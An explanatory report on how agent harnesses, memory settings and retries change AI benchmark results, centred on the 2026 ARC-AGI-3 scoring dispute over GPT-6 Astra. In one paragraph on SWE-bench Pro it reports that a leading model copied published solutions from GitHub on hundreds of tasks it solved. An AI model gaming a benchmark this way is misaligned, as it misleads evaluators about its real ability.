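This matters when people announce that a named model is AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or test. The society compared Astra's results with many proposed tests of general intelligence. It did not credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, because a more capable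 internal model had found it.

### How far the schemes rate bare models

The table below sets out what each scheme's wording implies. "Open" means that the definition does not decide the matter.

| Scheme | Words for what it rates | Do tools count? | Does added memory count? | Do several agents count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | "models" and "systems" | Open | Open | Open |
| OpenAI's stages | "AI" and "systems" | Yes, from level 3 | Yes, in practice from level 3 | Probably, at level 5 |
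| Hendrycks and colleagues | "an AI" | Search does not make up for poor recall | Only if it becomes part of the AI | Open |
| *The Geometry of Benchmarks* | "agent" | Yes, tool use can be a tested ability | Yes, memory can be a tested ability | Open |
| Burnell and colleagues | "the system as a whole" | Yes, if built in | Yes, if built in | Open |
| Legg's minimal AGI | "an artificial agent" | Open | Open | Open |

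As defined, none of these schemes rates only bare models. The scheme from Hendrycks and colleagues comes closest in principle, but they tested a product that chose among models. OpenAI's first two levels could apply to a bare model, but its third could not. Burnell and colleagues reject rating models alone outright. People attach levels to model names, so the claim that AGI levels ignore the system fits how people talk about the levels better than it fits the definitions.

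A stronger criticism is that most of the schemes do not specify which system they rate. To give a technology TRL 6, engineers must identify a relevant environment and demonstrate a prototype in it. Neither Morris and colleagues nor OpenAI requires a comparable record of the harness, tools, number of attempts or human help. Two testers could therefore follow the same scheme correctly and assign different levels to the same model weights.

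## When a system does more than its model

Studies differ on how much a harness can add to a model. In some comparisons, switching harnesses changed a model's score by more than 30 points, while in others it made no more difference than rerunning the same harness.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play the board game Go, combines a neural network with a search program. For any position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. The search program follows many lines of play from that position, runs the network on the positions they reach, and uses the results to choose a move. Without the search program, AlphaGo Zero plays the network's top choice.

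In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues rated both versions on the Elo scale, on which a player 200 points ahead should win about three games in four. With search and five seconds per move, the system was rated 5,185. The network alone was rated 3,055, a little below the 3,144 of the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. The program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, was rated 3,739. If the Elo formula holds over a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete system.

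Both versions use the same network, so search accounts for the whole difference of 2,130 points. But much of the network's own strength also comes from search. During training, AlphaGo Zero played against itself using search, and the network learned to predict the moves that search had chosen, so some of the system's ability ended up in the weights.

Go suits this arrangement because its rules are exact. The search program can compute how any series of moves would change the board, whereas a harness for a language model usually has to carry out an action to determine its effect.

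### Tools, memory and feedback

A harness leaves the weights unchanged, but its tools, memory and feedback can bring new tasks within the model's reach.

Tools supply information and precision that the model lacks. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks assembled with investment bankers, such as valuing a company from its filings and presenting the result in a spreadsheet. A model without tools might know how to value a company, but it could not look up last quarter's figures or save the workbook. More tools do not always help. Zhang and colleagues cite an agent at the software company Vercel whose success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent after its developers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

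Memory lets a system continue a task that has outgrown the model's context window. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which managing the context nearly doubled the score of a small model that could see only 20,000 tokens at a time. The paper's own results were less encouraging. Qwen3.8-27B attempted 45 hard coding tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that never shortens the history, and 11 attempts ended because the history no longer fit. Two harnesses that do shorten it lost at most one attempt this way, but they still failed most of the same tasks.

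Tests and error messages let a model correct its mistakes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of agents working on three benchmarks. Agents that checked their results were 13 to 87 per cent more likely to succeed, and agents that recovered from an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Easier tasks may explain part of this, since they leave an agent more time for checking and fewer errors to fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) controlled for the length of the run and the programming language, and still found that the odds of solving a coding task were roughly twice as high when the agent ran tests after its last change.

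*Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares 66 combinations of models and harnesses, reports that models start almost all repairs themselves after a failure. The result therefore often depends on whether the harness returns an error message that the model can act on.

### Ten tries at a 20 per cent success rate

A harness can also run the model several times and keep one of the answers. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task 20 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent and a checker always picks out a correct answer, the chance of success after n attempts is

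1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success on each attempt. For ten attempts at 20 per cent, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. The system usually succeeds, although the model inside it still fails four times out of five.

A weaker checker reduces the gain. Say it accepts every correct answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the harness submits the first answer that passes. Each attempt then passes with probability a = p + (1 − p)f, and the chance of submitting a correct answer within n attempts is

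(p / a) × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

The table shows the results for the same model.

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Success with ten attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 71% |
| 1 in 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 33% | 33% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

This model produces four wrong answers for every correct one, so even with a checker that accepts only one wrong answer in ten, more than a quarter of the answers that pass are wrong, and extra attempts cannot lower that share.

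Lean is a nearly perfect checker for mathematical proofs if people have stated the theorem correctly, but software tests are often weaker. For example, Dan and colleagues discarded one task about a cache because its tests covered only the error cases, so a function that always returned "false" would have passed.

Repeated attempts at a task are rarely independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a model succeeds on 20 per cent of attempts on average, but solves half of the tasks 40 per cent of the time and never solves the others. With ten attempts per task and a perfect checker, it would solve nearly all of the first half, for an overall success rate of about 50 per cent. The rate would be 89 per cent if every attempt at every task had an independent 20 per cent chance of success. If the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and always fails the others, ten attempts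 are no better than one.

Some benchmarks report the best of several attempts. This effectively gives the system a perfect checker, which it may not have in use.

### Comparisons that found large gains

Zhang and colleagues collected several cases in which a change of harness made a large difference. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 was tested on SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks from real software projects. It solved 45.9 per cent of the tasks in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in SEAL, which is about half of what Opus 4.5 gained from the change of harness.

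These figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, and not from a controlled experiment. On the original benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. A harness with web access could therefore score higher without helping the model to program better.

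Kapoor and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. They built a general harness with the same tools and prompts for every benchmark, and compared it with harnesses other researchers had designed for particular ones. The specialised harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on 50 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers.

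Some of the gaps on the coding tasks were large. Zhang and colleagues, using figures from the leaderboard, report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in the specialised harness and 34 per cent in the general one, while GPT-5 scored 46 and 12 per cent. The gap for OpenAI's smaller o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on 139 questions for general assistants, which can require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model tried every question three times in each of three harnesses. The simplest had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, another had the same model serve as planner, actor and rater, and the last required a complete plan before the model could use any tools. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56 per cent of the harder questions in the simplest harness and 84 per cent in the one with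 the rater.

That 28-point gap is the largest in the study, but it excludes runs disrupted by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest harness also had a full web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the harness organised the work.

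Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 coding tasks. They compared their minimal harness with two fuller ones. One shortened the history and retried failed tool requests, and the fullest could also check the model's work, detect repetition and return to an earlier state. Moving from the minimal harness to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 points for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 and by 13 for GLM-5.1. Within each harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart.

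A small model with a good harness can outperform a larger model without one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini in many different harnesses scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 without a harness on tests of reasoning about what other people believe. This comparison is fair for choosing between those two setups but poor for ranking the models, because only the smaller one had a harness.

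### Comparisons that found small differences

Other researchers have compared harnesses already in wide use and found much smaller differences. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, gave two models 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48 to 50 per cent, depending on the harness, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38 to 46 per cent. The differences between harnesses running the same model ranged from 0 to 8 percentage points, and most could have been due to chance.

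Token use varied far more. With Qwen, OpenCode used about 1.1 million tokens per solved task and Goose about 28,000, a ratio of roughly 40 to 1. They took a similar number of steps, so most of the difference came from the amount of text per step. The true ratio may be smaller because Vats and Golev relied on the harnesses' own token counts, and harnesses do not all count tokens the same way.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, blocked web access and tested three open-weight models on the remaining 642 tasks. The models ran in three harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. GLM-5.3 solved between 95.6 and 96.6 per cent of the tasks, Kimi K3 between 96.0 and 97.7, and Inkling between 84.1 and 91.6. Differences between tasks explained 32 per cent of the variance in outcomes, those between models 2.7 per cent and those between harnesses 0.3 per cent.

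The results are similar outside ordinary programming. Lau and colleagues ran their banking tasks three times in each of three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7, although GPT-5.2 took nearly twice as long in the slowest harness as in the fastest. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares three harness settings for three leading models on AI research tasks. Each model's best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 on the benchmark's scale across settings, and the models kept the same order. Average scores varied slightly more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi K2.7, which suggests that the harness affected a model's consistency more than its best performance.

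Liu and Han repeated runs with the same model and harness, a control that most of these comparisons lack. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 45 hard coding tasks, changing the harness typically changed a pass to a fail or the reverse on 13 per cent of the tasks, and so did repeating the same run. Changing the model changed the outcome on 26 per cent.

### Why the results disagree

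Much of the disagreement comes from which harnesses the studies compared. Zhang and colleagues started from a stripped-down harness, and Kapoor and colleagues compared specialised harnesses with a general one. The studies that found small differences mostly compared finished products, all of which can read files, run commands and return errors. Adding these basic functions to a harness that lacks them probably helps much more than refining them.

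Even the connection to the benchmark can affect a system's score. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection and 73.4 per cent with a complete one.

The relative effects of the model and the harness also depend on which models are tested. Zhang and colleagues chose three models because they were close together on a public leaderboard, so the differences between them were bound to be small. They calculated that the harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model. In Dan and colleagues' test, where Inkling was clearly weaker than the other two models, the model accounted for about nine times as much variance as the harness.

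Dan and colleagues' percentages are shares of the variance in individual outcomes, each of which is either solved or unsolved, and they can make a useful difference look tiny. Averaged over the three harnesses, Kimi K3 solved 97.1 per cent of the tasks and Inkling 88.5 per cent. That gap of 8.5 points would matter to anyone choosing a model, yet the model accounts for only 2.7 per cent of the variance. The best and worst harnesses, averaged over the models, were 3 points apart, but the harness accounts for only 0.3 per cent of the variance because variance depends on the squares of the differences.

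About 65 per cent of the variance remains unexplained. Each combination of model and harness ran each task only once, so the unexplained part combines chance with any tendency of a harness to help on some tasks and hinder on others. Zhang and colleagues' ratio uses average scores, which removes most of the variation between tasks. This is another reason not to compare the two sets of figures directly.

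Noise makes small studies hard to interpret. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five. A single run can also mislead. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another on the larger set of tasks. When Liu and Han repeated the test, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. That gap was statistically significant in the second run, but not when they combined the two runs.

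By this standard, an 8-point difference on 50 tasks is weak evidence, and so are gaps of a few points between models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The 34-point gaps on the leaderboard are much less likely to be due to chance.

**Interaction** means that the effect of a harness depends on the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better on web tasks in the BrowserUse harness, while OpenAI's did better in SeeAct. *Finding the Right Fit* reports that Claude scored higher than GPT on command-line tasks in OpenHands but lower in three other harnesses, by as much as 30 points in Pi. An average over models can hide such effects, since one model's gain may cancel another's loss. *When Agents Fail* (2026) warns of the same problem across benchmarks, as a Kimi model paired with Codex did worse than a baseline on one benchmark and better on another.

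Liu and Han traced one interaction between model and harness to a likely cause. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, it finished 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses on the larger set of tasks. Qwen sometimes exceeded the maximum response length. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed.

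### How far harnesses agree on the ranking of models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used data from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard to estimate how far two harnesses would agree on a ranking of models. When a benchmark has many tasks, their measure comes down to

agreement = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance)

Model variance here means differences between models that persist across harnesses. If a new harness adds ten points to every model's score, the interaction variance is zero and the agreement is 1. The agreement falls if the harness helps some models and harms others. The measure therefore depends on the order of the models, not on the size of a harness's effect.

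Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Both estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The plausible range is 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. These ranges do not overlap, so the choice of harness still seems to affect the ranking much more on Online Mind2Web than on CORE-Bench Hard.

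Adding tasks would hardly help where agreement is low. Hardy and colleagues also rated the reliability of each benchmark's ranking from 0 to 1. The ranking of models on Online Mind2Web scored 0.148, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise that only to 0.153, because the same few harnesses would still give the same models an advantage. Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, scored at least 0.935 on all nine benchmarks. The leaderboard can therefore show quite reliably which system did best, even where it cannot show which model did.

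### When the harness does the model's work

We may learn almost nothing about a model from a high score for the system that contains it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which agents collect trade records from a simulated service that returns errors and duplicates. Claude and Kimi models both scored 97.5, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

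The script did so well because the standard harness made the important decisions. It retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. The scoring was also lax and gave a set of invented records the same mark as the correct ones. The researchers then left the harness's decisions to the models and scored the submitted records against the true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.

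Software that automatically improves harnesses can produce the same result. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examines 21 settings in which such software achieved a significant gain. In 14 of them, more than half the gain came from extra computing time or from overfitting (adapting to the particular tasks in the test). For the smallest models, the software produced fixed rules that never used the model.

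Gains from extra computing time should be treated differently from gains from overfitting. A customer who pays for more computing time gets a better system. Gains from overfitting are worth much less because they shrink on new tasks.

### Whether better models need their harnesses less

Zhang and colleagues doubt that models will depend less on the software around them, called the harness, as they improve. They argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but what happens after a mistake still depends on the harness. They also point out that developers have redesigned their harnesses instead of removing them, and that an automated search for a better harness raised GPT-5.4's score on a command-line benchmark from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent.

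Developers may keep elaborate harnesses for other reasons, though, such as safety or convenience. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain for a fixed model and nearly doubled its token use. They also tested Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks after removing Claude Code's editing tools, removing its command line or going back to a version from a year earlier. None of these changes altered the number of tasks solved by more than one.

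Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that harnesses would matter less to more capable models. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst harness, leaving out runs that the connection fault disrupted. It lists the three Claude models from smallest to most capable.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
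| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Among the Claude models, the prediction holds for the easier questions and fails for the harder ones, where Opus has the largest gap of all. GPT-5.5 is also a leading model but changed little on either set, so capability alone does not explain the pattern.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) found similarly mixed results across ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks. Stronger models varied less between harnesses when success meant earning at least 80 per cent of the credit for a task (a correlation of −0.73), but there was almost no relationship when it meant earning full credit (+0.16).

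A ceiling effect could explain both results. A model that solves 97 per cent of the tasks in one harness can gain at most 3 percentage points from a better one, so harnesses will seem unimportant whenever the test is easy for the model. Dan and colleagues' evidence is also limited by this effect, since two of their three models solved at least 96 per cent of the tasks in nearly every harness. Liu and Han's hard tasks are a better test because Claude Opus 5.5 had room to improve. It solved 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks in every run, and no harness stood out, but 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

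Comparing the large gaps of 2025 with the small ones of 2026 does not settle the question either, because harnesses improved along with the models. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the choice among well-developed harnesses matters little on tasks a strong model can mostly solve. A harness can help more on tasks closer to the limit of the model's ability, such as the harder questions in Starace's test or the games in ARC-AGI-3.

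## A test case: the ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that built the benchmark, ran both tests. Six months earlier, it had said that official scores would involve no harness, because it wanted to measure models rather than the people who prepare them for a test. It changed its practice after a dispute with OpenAI over what a model should be allowed to remember between moves.

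### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical paper that introduced it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by trying things. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones.

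Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of the ten finished. It published 25 games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, which it calls "semi-private", to test commercial models through their developers' servers, and reserves the last 55 for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each level that the AI completes,

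level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 115 per cent. The human figure is the middle result among the testers who finished the level. Only moves in the game count, so an AI can think for as long as it likes. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it scores 25 per cent, and if it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each divided by 15. An AI that finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as people, and then gets stuck, scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 25 / 15, or 10 per cent. Because of the squaring, a harness that halves the total number of actions on a level, say from 20 to 10, quadruples the score for that level.

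No leading model reached 1 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26 for GPT-5.4 and 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's April revision of its paper, which also has an easier human baseline, puts Opus first with 0.50 per cent, followed by Gemini and then GPT-5.4, which has 0.20. Scores this low could show that the models were far behind people, but not which model was best.

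### The March rule

The foundation wrote that its official leaderboard "will not use a harness to report official scores". Every model would get the same short prompt and no tools. Developers of custom harnesses could publish results on a separate community leaderboard, whose results the foundation would not normally verify.

It gave two reasons. First, someone who has seen the public games can build the solutions into the software. The foundation demonstrated this with a program that scores 100 per cent on those games by replaying human moves. Second, someone who has not seen a particular game can still load a harness with strategies for games of this type, so a high score would partly measure the intelligence of the harness's designer. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, argued that ordinary people solve the games without such help, so a true AGI should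 be able to as well.

Two of the foundation's own entries on the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* illustrate the concern. A harness that included as much human knowledge as possible scored 95.3 per cent on the public games. OpenClaw, an agent harness that the foundation adapted to the benchmark, had memory and could run code, but scored only 5.2 per cent. The comparison is loose because the two entries may not have used equally capable models.

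Even under this rule, the model ran in a harness, as any bare model does, and the harness determined how much of the history the model saw at each move. The prompt included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The foundation had therefore made a decision about memory that mattered more than it seems to have expected.

### One harness, two games

The foundation also cited an experiment in which it hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on all 25. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

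The result for TR87 shows that Opus 4.6 could read the frames and send valid moves, so the format alone did not explain its failure. The foundation concluded that harnesses' good results on games their designers have seen do not carry over to unseen games. The Decoder described the 97.1 per cent as a score on a known game.

But neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with. The Duke harness therefore worked almost perfectly on one unfamiliar game and not at all on another. This is evidence that a harness can help more on some games than on others, which is a good reason not to judge it by its best game. It does not show that a harness helps only on games its designers know.

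It is also unclear how specific the Duke harness was to these games. According to the foundation's paper, the harness's main feature was that it let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. Such a tool could help with almost any long task. It was a custom aid mainly because researchers had developed it for this benchmark.

### A prompt that suited some models better

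In May the foundation published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which drew on 160 replays and reasoning records and attributed the low scores to the models. The models worked out what a key did but not the wider rule, mistook the games for Tetris or Frogger, or won a level by luck and learned nothing from it. GPT-5.5 in particular kept returning to old guesses instead of settling on one.

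A month later the foundation found a problem with its own prompt. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explained that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, often replied with only an action. Since the harness carried only the reply forward, these models then had no notes to use in later steps. The original prompt had only implied that notes would be useful, so the foundation rewrote it to say this explicitly. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000.

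Every model received the same wording, which put some of them at a disadvantage. A model that keeps returning to old guesses may be reasoning poorly, or it may have lost access to its earlier notes. The May replays could not separate these explanations because the harness affected everything the models did in them.

### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI took this further in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on 29 July 2026. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8 per cent, which surprised the company because the model had finished much longer commercial games. OpenAI examined the runs and traced the low score to two causes in the harness.

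- **The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move.** On the next move GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier actions and any brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again.
- **The harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.** A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see no more than about 42 frames. People need around 50 actions for one of the later levels of a game called vc33.

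OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and old messages were summarised instead of deleted, using the same kind of compaction as Codex. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to interpret each game from scratch. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two changes, so the figures do not show how much each contributed.

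Neither setting contains any information about the games, unlike a harness full of puzzle strategies. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex and had trained its models to work with them.

The correct baseline for the 38.3 per cent is 13.3 per cent, the score in the official harness on the same public games, which makes the gain not quite threefold. The official 7.8 per cent came from the semi-private games, so using it as the baseline would make the gain look nearly fivefold.

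Others compared scores across the two sets of games anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3 per cent with the 30.2 per cent that Claude Opus 5 had scored in the official test five days before OpenAI's article. NVIDIA announced that its agent system AVO had raised Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists that 100 per cent as a self-reported score on the public games, whereas the 30 per cent is the official score.

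The foundation's documents contradict each other about which set is harder. In its paper, the foundation calls the public games easier, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.9 per cent on them and 1.5 per cent on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says that the public games are harder and that semi-private scores should be higher. Nobody can therefore convert a score on one set into a score on the other.

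### What ARC Prize accepted

ARC Prize first defended its approach by arguing that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder, then said that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed. General-purpose settings were acceptable as long as nobody had developed them for this benchmark and every customer of the provider's API could use them. He admitted that this created "a potential parity issue" if providers used different settings, but thought it tolerable as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

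This was less of a retreat than it looks. The March paper had already allowed models to use tools behind their developers' interfaces, since outsiders could not see them. It also predicted that the best harness ideas would move behind those interfaces, as step-by-step reasoning had when it went from a prompting technique to a trained ability.

Chollet's distinction depends on who built an aid and for what purpose. That is a sensible way to stop people from tuning a harness to the test, but it can treat similar aids differently. The Duke harness and OpenAI's settings both helped a model use its past experience of a game, yet the first counted as a custom harness and the second as a general setting. If a provider offered searchable histories to all its customers, the same idea would presumably become acceptable, even though it would help the model in the same way as before.

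The distinction also favours companies that run their own servers. Such a company can add a memory feature to its interface and have it count as part of the product, but an independent developer who writes the same feature for one project has to use the community leaderboard.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two arrangements, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The **Standard harness** gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The **Provider Adapter** uses the provider's own features for managing context. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations.

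The foundation ran each version at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
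| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The published headline compares the best run in each harness, which scored 62.7 per cent for about $26,000 at maximum effort in one and 99.9 per cent for about $19,000 at high effort in the other. At maximum effort in both, the gap is 35.9 points. The foundation does not average repeated runs, so differences of a point or two within the right-hand column may be due to chance.

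With the adapter, Astra did well at every reasoning setting and cost less. Without it, the score depended heavily on how much the model reasoned. Oddly, the low setting did worse than no reasoning at all. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off thinks in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, while at low effort it thinks privately and loses the result.

The bottom row also suggests that preserved reasoning explains only part of the adapter's effect. The model in that row does no private reasoning, so it has little reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score by 61.5 points. The handling of long conversations probably accounts for much of that gain, although the foundation did not test the two features separately.

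The scores were soon repeated without the setups that produced them. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. Astra's score came from the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8.

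That is still an eightfold difference, so the headline of Constantin's article goes too far in the other direction. The newer model did much better than the older one in the same harness, and it also did much better with its memory intact than without it. No single figure can show how much of the 99.9 per cent came from each cause, because the adapter's benefit depends on the model that uses it.

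With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation described this as meaningful progress but did not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that much of the real world lacks.

### Whether the Standard harness is neutral

The foundation now says that its Standard harness compares models under a common interface, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. The foundation still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

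A common interface prevents a provider from gaining points through an undisclosed feature and lets outsiders rerun the test. It is also a fair test of one useful skill, deciding what to write down when everything else will be lost.

But the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The foundation's policy is to test people and AIs by the same procedure as far as possible. It applied this policy when it tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run its own programs. Because the human testers had no code interpreter, the foundation attributed those results to the model and its tools together. By the same reasoning, the adapter is closer to the human testers' conditions than the Standard harness is.

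The input also differs, since people look at a coloured picture while the models in OpenAI's tests received each frame as text. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. Given a grid of numbers, the model failed after 200 to 300 actions. Given a picture of the same grid, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. When it could also write code, it needed 6, while a person needs about 10. Banwait ran each version only once, on a single level, so the exact numbers mean little, but a difference of this size makes it hard to accept the foundation's view that perception was not holding the models back.

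Giving every model the same interface therefore still favors some models over others. A model that reasons in its visible output, or reads number grids easily, loses less in the Standard harness than one whose reasoning is hidden. This counts as a weakness in the second model only if someone would use it through such an interface.

### Results since September

The testing policy now provides for both harnesses, with separate and labelled results. This replaced the March promise to use no harness. Extra tools such as web search and code execution stay off unless the foundation declares them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores for several newer models.

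| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent without naming the harness. The score presumably comes from the adapter, since it is well above the model's Standard score. If so, the order of the two leading models depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by about 2 points with the adapter.

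Neither column ranks the models satisfactorily. The adapter scores are so close to 100 per cent that they hardly separate the models, while differences in the Standard scores partly reflect how well each model performs without its usual memory. The results list also puts GPT-5.6's 7.78 per cent in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95 per cent, which repeats the mismatch Constantin had criticised. The foundation plans to launch a harder benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027.

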